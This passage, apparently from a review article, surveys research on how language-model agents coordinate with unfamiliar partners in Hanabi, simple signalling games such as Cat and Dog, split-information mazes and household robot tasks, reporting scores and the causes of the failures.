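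By contrast, mixed pairs of reinforcement-learning agents trained through self-play often score far below both unmixed pairs. The mixed language-model teams could also have scored below teams made up only of the weaker model if the two models had relied on incompatible conventions. In five-player games, the gain is even larger than expected from one player's share of the turns. A fifth of the average 3.6-point gap between the models is about 0.7 points, although the gap may be wider with five players.

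Larger teams, however, are a weak test of cooperation between strangers. Only four of the ten pairs of players in a five-player team include Grok 3 Mini, and the other six are two copies of o4-mini. In a two-player game, every hint passes between different models. The researchers tried only one combination of models and never placed a single o4-mini in a team of Grok 3 Mini players.

The two models also received the same kind of prompt and kept the same kind of notes. Hayler and colleagues argue that independently developed agents are unlikely to share a specialised scaffold. A fuller test would give each model its own developer's scaffold, since the models responded differently even to identical instructions. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro took risks until it had lost two lives and then became cautious, while Grok 3 Mini avoided losing lives throughout.

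The in-between score could also mean that neither model used conventions much. Players who take hints literally have no private meanings to confuse, so changing partners would barely lower their score, but they would also miss the points that good conventions can earn. Researchers cannot distinguish this from successful adaptation to a new partner using scores alone. They would need to check whether the models interpreted hints differently when their partner changed.

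How researchers run and score the games can matter more than the change of partner. Ramesh and colleagues measured an average of 14.2 for DeepSeek-R1 in two-player games with a simple prompt, while the earlier test suite SPIN-Bench reported about 6 for the same model. Ramesh and colleagues also let teams that lost all three lives keep the points they had earned. Agashe and colleagues evidently did the same, since their version of GPT-4-turbo without the extra steps lost all its lives in every game but still averaged 4.33. Scores from these two studies therefore can't be compared directly with scores under the usual rule.

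### Partners modelled on human players

Dizdarević and colleagues followed the usual rule of using partners with established conventions. They wanted agents that play like people but cost less to test with than people do and behave the same way for every entrant. They trained the agents on 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live.

The researchers first trained programs to predict each human move from what the player had seen so far. This method, called behaviour cloning, copies common play well but often fails in unusual positions. When the cloned agents played with copies of themselves, they scored zero in 11% to 18% of two-player games and in 66% to 76% of three-player games.

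They then improved the cloned agents through self-play, with a penalty for moving away from human habits. In simplified form, training minimised

(1 − λ) × self-play loss + λ × D(clone, proxy)

The self-play loss is lower when the agent plays better. D is a standard measure of how far the proxy's probabilities for each move differ from the original clone's. The weight λ balances strong play against human-like play, and the researchers used values from 0.1 to 0.3. Without the penalty, the agents moved away from human conventions and coordinated badly with both the clones and the finished proxies.

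The finished proxies scored zero in fewer than 1% of games with copies of themselves. They averaged about 22.8 points with two players and 21.0 with three, compared with 23.1 and 22.9 in the human games. Their play was also fairly close to that of humans. In two-player games held out from training, a proxy's most likely move matched the human's 63% of the time, and the human's move was among its four most likely 95% of the time. In one game the researchers examined by hand, the proxies followed the H-Group conventions in 88% of their moves.

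The proxies are good stand-ins for one community of players. A family that learned Hanabi at home may use other conventions, or very few. Dizdarević and colleagues left direct tests between people and the proxies for future work, so real players may adapt to a confused partner in ways the proxies do not.

DeepSeek-R1 played Hanabi without training on the game, using one of two prompts. The basic prompt contained the rules of the game and the current position. The other added a written description of the beginners' level of the H-Group conventions, including the rules in the example with Alice and Bob. DeepSeek-R1 played 100 games, while the trained agents played 1,000.

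| Agent playing with the human proxies | Two players: mean (median) | Three players: mean (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, fourth level | 21.04 (22) | not tested |
| Trained to partner a cloned human | 19.41 (20) | 11.89 (12) |
| Trained with a varied population of self-play agents | 14.01 (16) | 11.55 (6) |
| Other-play | 13.91 (19) | 12.87 (18) |
| Same method as the proxies, with far fewer human games | 12.76 (15) | 14.03 (16) |
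| Ordinary self-play | 10.16 (14) | 6.34 (0) |
| DeepSeek-R1 with written conventions | 9.91 (0) | 14.62 (18) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 (0) | 14.38 (18) |
| Behaviour cloning with far fewer human games | 2.12 (0) | 3.31 (0) |

The two-player results are evidence against the idea that training on human text is enough to make a model a reliable partner. Even with the conventions in its prompt, DeepSeek-R1 did no better than an ordinary self-play agent, the kind of agent language models were supposed to improve on. The off-belief agent, which had learned from no human games, scored more than twice as much.

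The median of zero is more informative than the mean because it implies that, with written conventions, DeepSeek-R1 and its partner lost all three lives in at least half of their games. For the overall mean to reach 9.91, the remaining games must have averaged at least 19.8 out of 25, so the pair usually did well when it survived. The 25-point maximum also means that the pair cannot have lost much more than 60% of its games. The same play would have scored considerably higher under Ramesh and colleagues' scoring rule.

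Misunderstood hints could easily produce this pattern. If DeepSeek-R1 hints red to tell a proxy which of its cards are red, the proxy may play the wrong card and lose a life, because it has learned from people who use such hints to mean "play your leftmost marked card". DeepSeek-R1 could make the opposite mistake and ignore a hint that meant "play". Dizdarević and colleagues did not trace the lost games to particular causes, and errors about the rules or the position could also have contributed. Their leaderboard has no score for teams made up only of DeepSeek-R1, so it does not show how much of the weakness came from playing with unfamiliar partners.

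In three-player games, DeepSeek-R1 had the highest average score of any agent tested under the same limits. It led the best trained agent by 0.59 points, which is less than the standard error of about one point for a 100-game average when scores are split between zero and around 20. The strongest two-player agent was not tested because the researchers had no three-player version of it. An agent trained to partner a clone of human players, built from the full human dataset, which entrants could not use, averaged 18.80.

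The three-player test also measures something slightly different from the two-player test. It covers all seating arrangements. In some, the tested agent takes two of the three seats and so plays partly with a copy of itself. In others, it takes one seat, and two proxies that understand each other play two-thirds of the turns. Either arrangement could reduce the effect of misunderstandings between DeepSeek-R1 and a proxy, but the other agents played under the same arrangements, and several scored lower than they had with two players. It is not clear why DeepSeek-R1 improved so much.

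### Knowing a convention and using it

Adding the written conventions raised DeepSeek-R1's two-player mean from 5.43 to 9.91, a difference too large to be explained by the limited number of games. The H-Group conventions are public, so they may have been in the model's training text. But the basic prompt did not say that the model's partners followed them, so even a model that had fully learned them would have had no way to be sure they applied. The Nottingham prompt had a similar effect on some of the focal-point questions.

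In three-player games, the same text raised the mean score only from 14.38 to 14.62, well within the margin of error. So giving a model the written rules and telling it that the partner used them was not enough for consistently good play.

Using even a beginners' convention takes several steps. In the example with Alice and Bob, Bob has to find his next discard, see which cards the hint just marked, select the one it refers to, and decide whether Alice wants him to play it or keep it. An error at any step can lose the team a life. The prompts for DeepSeek-R1 showed the marks on each card and the teammates' latest actions, but not the full history of the game. If the model didn't act on a "play" hint at once, later prompts might show only that the card was red. The proxies chose their moves using everything they had observed since the start of the game.

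The prompt also contained conflicting advice. Its instructions were to play a card only when certain that it was playable, but the conventions sometimes require a player to play a card that nobody has hinted at. The published three-player prompt also mistakenly gives the team three hint tokens and eight lives instead of eight tokens and three lives, although it later gives the correct rule that losing three lives ends the game. DeepSeek-R1 might therefore have done better with a better prompt.

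Other experiments point to the same gap between understanding a situation and acting well in it. Agashe and colleagues wrote 198 multiple-choice questions about positions from Hanabi, Overcooked and two other cooperative games. GPT-4-turbo correctly answered more than 80% of the questions about the state of the game, but even the best model scored below 40% on questions about which action would most help the team.

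*Don't Make the LLM Read the Graph* (Sun, Meng et al., 2026) compares single Hanabi decisions with complete games. In one test position, the player must recognize that a hinted card has to wait until someone else has played. Llama 3.1 70B chose correctly in all 20 trials of one experiment and in 60% of trials in another. But in complete games without extra help, it averaged only 3.4 points. A complete game requires dozens of sound decisions in a row, each of which depends on remembering the earlier ones.

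In the same study, a prompt with written conventions had the highest average in complete games, 6.4 points compared with 2.8 for the basic prompt. But that average comes from only five games, and the prompt also left out a transcript of earlier moves. Removing the transcript from the basic prompt was enough to raise its average to 4.2. A related prompt with conventions and extra notes on what partners knew averaged 3.9 over 12 games. The conventions may have helped, but the wording and the amount of other text seem to matter about as much.

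All these full-game scores come from models released by mid-2025. Later models reason much better and probably make fewer errors about the rules and the position, which should raise their scores with any partner. But better reasoning alone is not enough for a model to know which conventions a stranger follows. Hayler and colleagues, whose study includes newer models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, report that the coordination failures they found in a much smaller signalling game also occur in a simplified version of Hanabi.

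## Why do they miscoordinate even in very simple games?

When a team fails at Hanabi, its score does not show whether the players forgot a hint, misread the position or followed incompatible conventions. Hayler and colleagues therefore used games with so few moves that little besides coordination can go wrong. The models know all the rules and payoffs, and in several games each player acts only once. Many of the games come from earlier research on reinforcement learning, which allows some comparison with agents trained that way.

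### Text agents, code agents and their partners

The study uses two simple scaffolds. A text agent receives a new prompt for each action and reads the rules, its role and the history of the game before choosing. A code agent reads the rules and writes a Python program for both players before the game begins, and the program then plays without calling the model again. Such programs run faster and cost less than prompting a model for each move, and researchers already use language models to write control programs for robots and driving systems.

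Agents played with three kinds of partner. In self-play, a text agent plays with a copy of itself, while a code agent's program plays both roles. The second test, for code agents only, pairs two programs that the same model wrote separately, which resembles pairing reinforcement learning agents from separate training runs. The third test pairs agents from different models.

Self-play is much easier for code agents than for text agents, because a model that writes both halves of a program can make them agree. A text agent in one role cannot see what its copy will decide in the other, so text agents can miscoordinate even with themselves.

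The prompts stated that partners would be independent and instructed the models to score highly with them. The code agents' prompt also included a warning that incompatible conventions and arbitrary role choices often cause poor coordination. So the models had no reason to expect a partner who shared their habits.

### Cat and Dog

Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and a wall hides the animal from Bob. She can turn on a lamp on Bob's side, leave it off, remove the wall and lose 5 points, or end the game and gain 1 point. If the game continues, Bob can either guess the animal, gaining 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong, or take 0.5 points without guessing. They share all gains and losses.

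Removing the wall lets Bob see the animal and guarantees −5 + 10 = 5 points. Using the lamp loses no points and could earn the full 10, but only if Bob reads it as Alice intends. "On means cat" and "on means dog" work equally well, and the players have not agreed on either. Leaving the lamp off has the same problem, because Bob may treat that as a signal too.

Let p be the probability that Bob uses Alice's code. If he is certain to guess, signalling earns on average

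10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

This exceeds the safe 5 points only when p is above 0.75. With no reason to expect one code rather than the other, p is 0.5 and signalling earns zero points on average, which is worse than ending the game at once. Alice needs an even higher p if Bob might decline to guess. If he guesses only half the time, p must be above 0.975.

Bob should guess if he is more than 52.5% confident, because at that confidence his expected score from guessing, 20 × 0.525 − 10, equals the 0.5 points he could take instead. A slight leaning towards one code is enough to make him guess, so Alice can't count on him to take the 0.5 points when he is unsure.

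Hu and colleagues introduced the game in their paper on off-belief learning. They trained ten self-play agents separately, and each settled on one of the two codes. Across all pairings, the agents scored +10 about half the time and −10 the rest. Agents trained with off-belief learning removed the wall and scored 5 with every partner. The lamp has no literal meaning for these agents to act on, so Alice has to remove the wall to let Bob know the animal.

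### What the models did

Language models often took the risk. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used the lamp to mean "cat", which worked when its partner was a copy of itself. In one game, it played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini acknowledged in its written reasoning that there was "no inherent reason to prefer one over the other". It then paired the lamp with the cat, the first animal named in the rules, considered removing the wall, and decided that 10 points were worth the risk. GPT-5.2 reasoned that a light is an active warning, so by natural convention it must mean "dog". It did not consider declining to guess, and the pair lost 10 points.

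The researchers gave each model the same position 100 times to map its strategy. As Alice, Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral-14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned on the lamp regardless of which animal they saw. This is worse than choosing the wrong code, because even a partner who knew Alice's habits perfectly would learn nothing from the lamp and could only guess. Over 100 games with its own copy, Grok averaged −0.75 points, statistically indistinguishable from the zero expected from guessing. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about three-quarters of the time and averaged 4.50.

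The lamp is probably uninformative because a text agent chooses only after seeing the animal. A model that sees a cat can conclude that the lamp naturally means "cat", and in a separate game it can reason the same way about a dog, without comparing the two cases. A code agent has to write instructions for both animals. Code agents' programs averaged 9.75 when paired with themselves, so their lamps did carry information, but programs written by different models averaged −0.51 together.

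Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the safe strategy. They removed the wall as Alice, and as Bob they declined to guess when they saw only the lamp. Both are weaker than the larger models at mathematics and coding.

Coordination got worse when Hayler and colleagues told the models in the prompt that their partner was a copy of themselves. A model that always finds the same code natural should do well with this information. These models behaved as if they had such a stable code, but they didn't. GPT-5.2 removed the wall only about 5% of the time and otherwise turned on the lamp regardless of the animal. The two smaller models had removed the wall more than 95% of the time when they saw a dog, but now did so only about half the time, and they guessed more often as Bob.

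The same information did no such harm in Ballestero and colleagues' matching tasks, where two copies succeed by giving the same favourite answer every time. In Cat and Dog, the two players have different jobs, and Bob learns nothing if Alice always gives the same answer. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* suggests that shared identity can hurt in games that need different roles because it gives the players no way to decide who does what and may push both towards the same rule.

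### Changing the words but not the game

Hayler and colleagues next changed the game's description but not its payoffs. In one version, Alice chose between a red and a blue light instead of between on and off. The GPT models then removed the wall more often, while Qwen3-14B and OLMo removed it less often. Translating the rules into German also changed the models' behavior, and Qwen3-14B in particular became more likely to end the game immediately. Grok, Ministral and GPT-5 Mini kept sending useless signals in both versions.

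These changes shouldn't matter to an agent that has worked out the value of each option. Different wording alone weakened the safe result of the two small models, so that result was less robust than it first looked.

The code agents show how wording can produce incompatible codes. Many of them put both lists in order and matched the first item in one with the first in the other. "Cat" comes before "dog" alphabetically, and people usually say "on" before "off", so some programs turned the lamp on to mean "cat". Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, which put "off" first and reversed the code. Alphabetical order would also put "off" first. In German, *Hund* comes before *Katze*, so two agents reading the same website in different languages could apply the same rule and still disagree.

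### More reasoning and newer models

Raising GPT-5 Mini's reasoning setting from low to high lowered its average score in Cat and Dog from 3.23 to 0.86. Longer reasoning made the model more likely to invent a convention and assume that its partner would follow it. Hayler and colleagues describe the same pattern for Grok 4.1 Fast. Its scores were 1.20, −0.75 and 0.41 at the low, medium and high settings, but each has a standard error of about one point, which is too large to establish a trend.

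Newer and larger models responded differently. Claude Opus 5 never removed the wall at the low setting, but removed it in 13% of cases at the medium setting and 74% at the high one. Grok 4.5's rate rose from 26% to 49%. GPT-5.6 Sol's rose only from 6% to 11%, far below the rate of the older GPT-5.2.

Some reasoning does seem to be necessary. When the researchers switched it off for Qwen3-14B and OLMo, both models played much worse.

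A later, smaller test also shows how much behaviour can change between versions. It paired Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 with each other and with their own copies, for five games in each arrangement. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored exactly 5, the result of removing the wall, in all 20 of its games as Alice, whereas its predecessor had relied on the lamp. Even with Gemini's games included, pairs of different models averaged only about 2.9 points. Developers would have to test each new version, because neither a model's general ability nor its predecessor's behaviour predicts what it will do in this game.

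### The same trouble in other games

Cat and Dog is one of nine games in the main comparison. For each game, Hayler and colleagues recorded how often two copies of a text agent failed to coordinate, which they defined as scoring at or below a threshold.

| Game | What the players have to manage | Failures, Grok 4.1 Fast | Failures, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | Avoid relying on a code they have not agreed | 53% | 9% |
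| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | Choose between two equally good codes and a safe option | 21% | 20% |
| Tiny Hanabi | Find the one best code, which runs against alphabetical order | 23% | 10% |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | Build a code over ten rounds | 4% | 16% |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions with permuted signals | Build a code when Alice cannot see which signal reaches Bob | 8% | 14% |
| Narrow Tunnel | Decide who gives way | 0% | 2% |
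| Brittle Bridge | Decide who crosses first | 14% | 10% |
| Permuted Levers | Match over ten rounds when each player sees different lever numbers | 2% | 2% |
| Matrix Game | Settle on one of many equally good cells in a grid | 34% | 22% |

Hayler and colleagues conclude that both models failed too often in seven of the nine games, all except Narrow Tunnel and Permuted Levers. Their standard is strict because they expect almost no failures in games this simple.

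The count of seven doesn't reflect large differences in scores. In Ad-Hoc Conventions, which repeats a version of Cat and Dog for ten rounds, the safe strategy earns 50 points. Grok averaged 95.8 and GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7, so both usually built a working code once they could see the results of earlier rounds. In Brittle Bridge, the bridge collapses if both players stay on it for more than one turn in a row, and they lose 1,000 points. Grok averaged about −150 over 50 games, so it must have caused several collapses. GPT-5.2 averaged −13, which would be impossible with even one collapse, so its failures were slow crossings.

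Permuted Levers counts a game as a failure only if the players never match in ten rounds. This threshold is lenient, since players choosing at random among the five levers would avoid failure about 89% of the time. The two models matched in about six and seven rounds out of ten. That is well above the two expected by chance, but a 2% failure rate could make their coordination look nearly perfect.

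The text agents failed least often in games where players can watch each other and try again. In Narrow Tunnel, two players swap ends of a passage whose middle has room for only one. A clash wastes a turn, after which either player can back off. In Cat and Dog, by contrast, the first misunderstanding determines the result.

Code agents had more trouble in Narrow Tunnel, because a program that isn't written to handle a different partner can't adapt to one. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that the player travelling right should yield, calling this a natural rule. GPT-5.2 gave the same player priority. If Claude's program controls the player travelling right and GPT's controls the other, both wait. If they swap places, both try to enter and neither can move. Hayler and colleagues compare this kind of deadlock to a filmed incident in which two Waymo cars met at a narrow passage and each yielded to the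 other.

The scores of the code agents' programs, averaged over five models, show how much depends on the partner.

| Game | One program in both roles | Separate programs, same model | Programs from different models | Safe strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 | 5 |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | 96.33 | 76.19 | 25.49 | 50 |
| Tiny Hanabi | 9.48 | 7.40 | 6.48 | 8 |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | 9.87 | 9.53 | 9.53 | 8 |

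In the first three games, programs from different models scored less than they would have by playing safe. Self-play training is known to produce this kind of brittle cooperation, but no one had trained these models on the games. The results in the middle column are less certain because they come from only three pairs of programs per model.

Separate programs from the same model can be incompatible too. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the same code for Cat and Dog every time, and its programs scored a perfect 10 with each other, but Claude Opus 4.5's programs averaged −7.5.

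In Permuted Levers, an identical partner can even make matching harder. If both players switch to the lever the other has just pulled, they swap levers and fail to match again. Claude's programs averaged 2.27 matches when paired with themselves, barely more than chance, and 6.20 when paired with programs from other models.

### A human convention that caused a failure

Hayler and colleagues ran text agents on a small version of Hanabi to check whether the same problems appear in a fuller game. This version has three colours, three ranks, three hint tokens, a single life and a perfect score of 9. The language models scored well below the 7.7 points of Forkel and colleagues' high-randomness self-play agents. Most of the language models' failures came from assuming a convention that the partner did not follow.

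In one game, the team had already played the yellow 1. GPT-5.2 held a second yellow 1, now useless, that an earlier hint had marked as a 1. It had also just drawn a red 1, which it could safely play. Gemini 3 Pro hinted "1", which covered both cards. Gemini reasoned that GPT-5.2 would play the red 1 because only that card would be newly marked.

GPT-5.2 interpreted the hint using the Good Touch principle, a convention among human players that hints should mark only cards the team will eventually play. It concluded that both cards must be useful and played the older one, which was the duplicate. As a result, the team lost its only life and its whole score.

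Both inferences were reasonable, and GPT-5.2's came from a convention human players use. Gemini had broken that convention without realising that its partner relied on it. Another human convention, the H-Group rule to play a newly hinted card, would have led GPT-5.2 to the right card.

### When the wording helps

Language-model agents can also use shared meanings in the text to solve coordination problems that reinforcement learning fails to solve. In Tiny Hanabi, each player holds card 1 or card 2 and chooses A, B or C, and the second player sees the first player's choice. If both choose B, they earn 8 points whatever their cards. To earn 10, the first player has to use A and C to reveal which card they hold.

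In the Fixed version, either code works, so methods designed for zero-shot coordination choose the safe 8. The code agents nearly all used A for card 1 and C for card 2, and programs from different models averaged 9.53. This choice is as arbitrary as the lamp's meaning, but letters and numbers each have one obvious order, unlike "on" and "off".

The benefit did not extend to text agents. When paired with copies of themselves in the same game, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 7.80 and GPT-5.2 averaged 7.88, slightly less than they would have earned by always choosing B.

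The original Tiny Hanabi has almost the same rules, but with its payoffs, only the reverse code (A for card 2 and C for card 1) always earns 10. A method based only on payoffs would therefore choose that code. GPT-5.2 worked this out when writing its program. Claude Opus 4.5 instead wrote a program that used A for card 1 and B for card 2, called it natural, and accepted an expected score of 9. This ordering rule had helped in the other game, but here it was one source of conflict, and pairs of programs from different models averaged 6.48.

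The best evidence for the value of human knowledge comes from Hint-Guess, a game that Ma, Liu and colleagues designed to test intuitive signals (*Learning to Coordinate with Humans using Action Features*, 2022). Two players have five cards each. Every card has a number and a letter, and both players can see all ten. The hinter knows which of the guesser's cards is the target and shows one of their own cards as a clue.

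The game sometimes requires a subtler inference than looking for an exact match. Suppose that, in a smaller version, the hinter holds 1B and 3C, and the guesser holds 1B and 2A. If the hinter shows 3C, the guesser should choose 2A, even though the two cards have nothing in common, because a hinter who wanted 1B would have shown 1B.

Ma and colleagues had ten students give clues in 150 games and then guess from each other's clues. They were right 75% of the time, compared with 28% for random choices. Ordinary self-play agents succeeded in 85% of games with their training partner but in only 27% with agents from other training runs. Other-play raised the success rate with agents from other runs to only 35%, and off-belief agents remained at chance because their training removes the free signals this game depends on.

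Text agents from different companies matched the human success rate without training on the game. In three of four small test positions, they always gave the clue a person would be expected to give, and in the hardest position they gave it 94% of the time. This is good evidence that language models can coordinate with strangers where common reinforcement learning methods fail. Other kinds of agents can have this advantage too. Ma and colleagues also built a network that compares the features of possible actions with those of the cards in view, and it guessed correctly from 77% of the students' clues. But some training runs produced agents that matched similar cards and others produced agents that matched dissimilar ones, and only the first kind played with people.

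The language models also made mistakes that people probably wouldn't. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed a 1C to indicate the guesser's 1C. The guesser, Grok 4.1 Fast, ignored the match and sorted both hands into lists. Because 1C was second in Claude's list, Grok chose the second card in its own list, a 2A.

Code agents routinely played this way. They devised elaborate sorting schemes, no program used the inference about 3C and 2A, and the programs did badly with each other. GPT-5.4 gave the expected clue in every test position as a text agent, but as a code agent it wrote an intricate indexing scheme that another model was unlikely to reproduce. A model that knows how humans communicate may therefore not use that knowledge in a particular scaffold.

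### Finding a strategy that trial and error misses

Language models also did well in the trampoline–tiger game from *Self-Explaining Deviations for Coordination* (Hu, Sokota and colleagues, 2022). Alice stands on a balcony, sees whether Bob's lever will open a trampoline below her or release a tiger, and decides whether to jump. Bob sees her decision but not what the lever does, and then decides whether to pull it. The best plan is for Alice to jump only when the lever will open a trampoline, and for Bob to pull it only when she jumps.

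Trial and error seldom finds this plan, because neither agent can improve by changing alone. While Bob isn't pulling the lever, every jump is a disaster, so Alice learns to stay put. While she stays put, pulling the lever gains nothing and may release the tiger, so Bob learns to leave it alone. Hu and colleagues ran two widely used reinforcement learning methods on the game. MAPPO found the best plan in only 2 of 20 runs, and QMIX found it in none of 24. A planning method they designed for such situations found it every time.

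Several language models found the plan when writing code, and their programs worked together. The models could infer from the description that a sensible Alice would jump only if there were a trampoline. The researchers compare this inference to that of an emergency dispatcher who realised that a woman who "ordered a pizza" could not speak freely.

The published solution may have been in the models' training text, but they failed at Cat and Dog, which has been public for even longer. A more important difference is that a jump has only one sensible meaning, while a lamp has two. The result shows that language models can draw useful conclusions from a partner's actions when the rules determine what those actions mean, but not that they can choose between equally good conventions.

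### When two sensible rules compete

In the Semantic Selection game, players again have to pull the same lever. One lever pays 1.01 points, slightly more than the others, and the description of another includes a big red arrow. A player could reasonably choose the lever with the highest payoff or the most conspicuous one, and either choice succeeds if both players make it.

The extra payoff is tiny compared with what a player loses by missing a match, so each player's best choice depends almost entirely on which rule the partner will follow. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the lever with the arrow in all six runs. Only Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the highest payoff across all games of this kind, and the other models switched between the two rules. Programs from different models therefore scored poorly together.

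A model that compared the payoffs would have had a clear answer without the arrow, which added a second, competing focal point. A cue in the text is most likely to help when the payoffs leave players undecided and the cue points to only one answer, as in Tiny Hanabi Fixed. Real tasks come with names, file orders and instructions that developers did not choose as coordination cues, so agents may often face several cues at once.

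### Weak theory of mind, or no sign that a convention is missing?

An Alice who signals in Cat and Dog may not have noticed that the players lack an agreed code, or she may have noticed but misjudged how Bob would read the lamp, which is a failure of theory of mind. Hayler and colleagues think both mistakes contribute, but their experiments cannot separate them.

In its written reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro recognised that the choice of code was arbitrary but signalled anyway, so that failure did not come simply from overlooking the problem. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, treated one code as natural, and its reasoning showed no sign of considering the other. The researchers also found that models were strongly averse to giving up 5 points to remove the wall, which could lead an agent to signal even if it understood the risk.

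Such reasoning is imperfect evidence, however. For three openly downloadable models, Hayler and colleagues checked that the explanation given with each action matched the longer reasoning that came before it. This match makes the explanations more credible, but it does not prove that either text caused the choice. They could not run the same check on models such as GPT-5.2, whose full reasoning was not available.

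A more direct test would be to ask Alice, before she acts, how likely Bob is to share her code. An answer of 90% would suggest that she has a poor model of her partner or wrongly believes a convention exists. If she answered 50% and still used the lamp, she would have understood the uncertainty but failed to act on it.

The researchers also did not test people in Cat and Dog. Removing the wall is the best choice if both codes are equally likely, but people might favour one code strongly enough to pass the 75% threshold. The results show that these models are often unreliable partners for one another, but not whether people would do better.

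## Does talking with the partner solve the problem?

Alice and Bob could have solved Cat and Dog with one message saying that the lamp means "cat". Most reinforcement learning partners cannot send such a message. Some learn to exchange signals, but Davidson and colleagues point out that these signals rarely work with new partners or in new tasks. Language-model agents already share a language when they meet, so two strangers could agree on conventions as needed.

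However, conversation has its own conventions. If one agent writes "(1,2)" for row 1, column 2, and the other reads it as column 1, row 2, they can agree on a move while meaning different squares. People build common ground by checking for such misunderstandings as they talk, a process psychologists call grounding. In the experiments below, both agents have the same goal, so unlike bargaining partners, who might mislead each other, they have no reason to do so.

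### A maze with half the map each

Davidson and colleagues gave two agents text maps of the same 6 × 6 maze. Each map left out a random half of the squares, but together the two maps showed the whole maze. The agents had up to 50 turns of conversation to get from start to goal, and both had to agree to each move. They could describe the maze however they liked. Another language model then extracted their route from the transcript, and a program checked it under many possible coordinate systems.

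The score measures progress. If the shortest route has a steps and the agents finish b steps from the goal, they score

(a − b) / a

A pair that stops two steps short in an eight-step maze therefore scores 0.75.

Of the 32 models tested, about half solved nearly every maze when working alone with the full map. When a single agent received both half-maps and had to combine them, about a third of the models did clearly worse. Scores fell most when each model worked with a copy of itself, and nearly every model scored lower than it had alone. GPT-5 still scored 0.99. GPT-4.1 mini could solve the mazes alone, but with its copy it averaged 0.39 and finished only 1% of them.

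Two copies of Grok 3 made the coordinate mistake described above. The start was at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5), which are the same in either order, so the mismatch was not apparent at first. Better pairs prevented such mistakes in their first message. OpenAI's o3 opened by defining its coordinates, giving its position, sharing its half of the map and asking for the missing squares. GPT-4.1 mini explained what the map symbols meant but proposed no way of naming squares. Across 53 pairings, pairs that did more of this preparation scored higher, even after the researchers controlled for model strength. The researchers caution that this does not prove the preparation caused the higher scores.

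### The cost of working in a pair

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, extended the design to 32 tasks and 11 models from seven providers. They define the cost of pairing, which they call the collaboration tax, as

tax = score of one agent with all the information − score of two copies with half each

Each score is an average over 50 runs. The single agent gets one chance to review its answer, because a pair has many turns to correct itself.

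The spatial tasks are mostly mazes and routes. The relational tasks include tracing ancestors through a family tree when each agent knows only some of the parents. The constraint tasks include scheduling events when each agent knows the availability of half the participants.

| Task type | One agent, whole problem | One agent, both halves | Two copies, half each | Cost of pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
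| Spatial | 0.748 | 0.699 | 0.426 | 0.322 |
| Relational | 0.897 | 0.869 | 0.697 | 0.200 |
| Constraint | 0.867 | 0.841 | 0.738 | 0.129 |

On the spatial tasks, a single agent scores 0.748 and a pair scores 0.426, a drop of 0.322, or 43%. Only 0.049 of this drop comes from having to merge two partial maps, because a single agent given both maps scores 0.699. The other 0.273 appears only when two agents divide the work. The models can therefore do most of the reasoning the task requires, but they score much lower when they have to do it through conversation.

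Working in pairs lowered every model's score most on spatial tasks and least on constraint tasks, where pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and pairs of DeepSeek-V4-Pro outscored a single agent. Stronger models lost less overall, while the weakest lost about half of their solo performance.

### How the conversations fail

Sun and colleagues sorted the failures into four stages. In the first, an agent states something that neither agent's information supports. In one street-map task, a copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced a "combined map" before its partner had shared anything usable. It had swapped the rows and columns of its own walls, so the map put them in the wrong places. The partner corrected some coordinates but never questioned the walls, and the agreed route relied on their wrong positions.

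Agents also fail to ask for information they lack. Two copies of GPT-4o mini solving a logic puzzle took turns announcing clues but never asked for a specific fact, and they got one of twelve answers right. At the third stage, agents don't combine their information before deciding. Two copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro declared a maze solved after agreeing on only one step. Finally, the agent that receives an answer accepts it without checking. In another DeepSeek game, an agent drew a combined map with a wall at (3,4), proposed a route through that wall, and ended the game in the same message.

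About two-thirds of failed runs showed at least two of these problems, but 13% showed none, so the four stages do not explain every failure. A language model labelled the runs, and its labels agreed moderately to substantially with the majority view of four human experts on a sample of 100 runs.

To test whether correcting these habits would help, the researchers told agents to cite the source of each claim, ask a specific question, write out the combined information, and have the partner recompute the answer before finishing. Together, these instructions recovered about 38% of the score lost by pairing, give or take 14 percentage points. On spatial tasks, nearly all the benefit disappeared without the instruction to recompute. This is better evidence than the labels provide that skipping this check causes failures. The size of the benefit is less certain, because the average score rose by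 0.079 in the main analysis but by only 0.037 in another comparison covering 31 tasks.

### When talking lowers the score

Agents in the maze cannot succeed without talking, but household robots can also learn about a home by exploring it, so researchers can compare talking partners with silent ones. *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (Dongre and Hakkani-Tür, 2026) uses PARTNR, a collection of household tasks in simulated homes. One copy of a model controlled a four-legged robot and another controlled a humanoid, and the robots started in different rooms. Each robot saw only what it had explored, and only the humanoid could clean, fill or pour things, or switch them on or off.

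The researchers counted a conflict when both agents chose the same action on the same target at the same time. In one arrangement, sending a message used up a turn. In the other, agents could send a message and act in the same turn. These are the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Communication | Tasks completed | Decisions in conflict | Messages per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 94% | 0 |
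| Messages cost a turn | 53% | 2% | 3.8 |
| Messages cost a turn, prompt encourages talking | 47% | 0% | 4.2 |
| Free messages | 41% | 22% | 13.4 |
| Free messages, prompt encourages talking | 39% | 1% | 19.2 |

Talking almost eliminated conflicts but reduced success. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large showed the same pattern when sending a message used up a turn, with success falling by 37 and 5 percentage points, respectively. Lost turns can't be the main reason for the drop, because success did not recover when messages did not use up a turn. The conflict measure also seems to count a lot of harmless duplication, since silent agents were in conflict 94% of the time and still completed most tasks.

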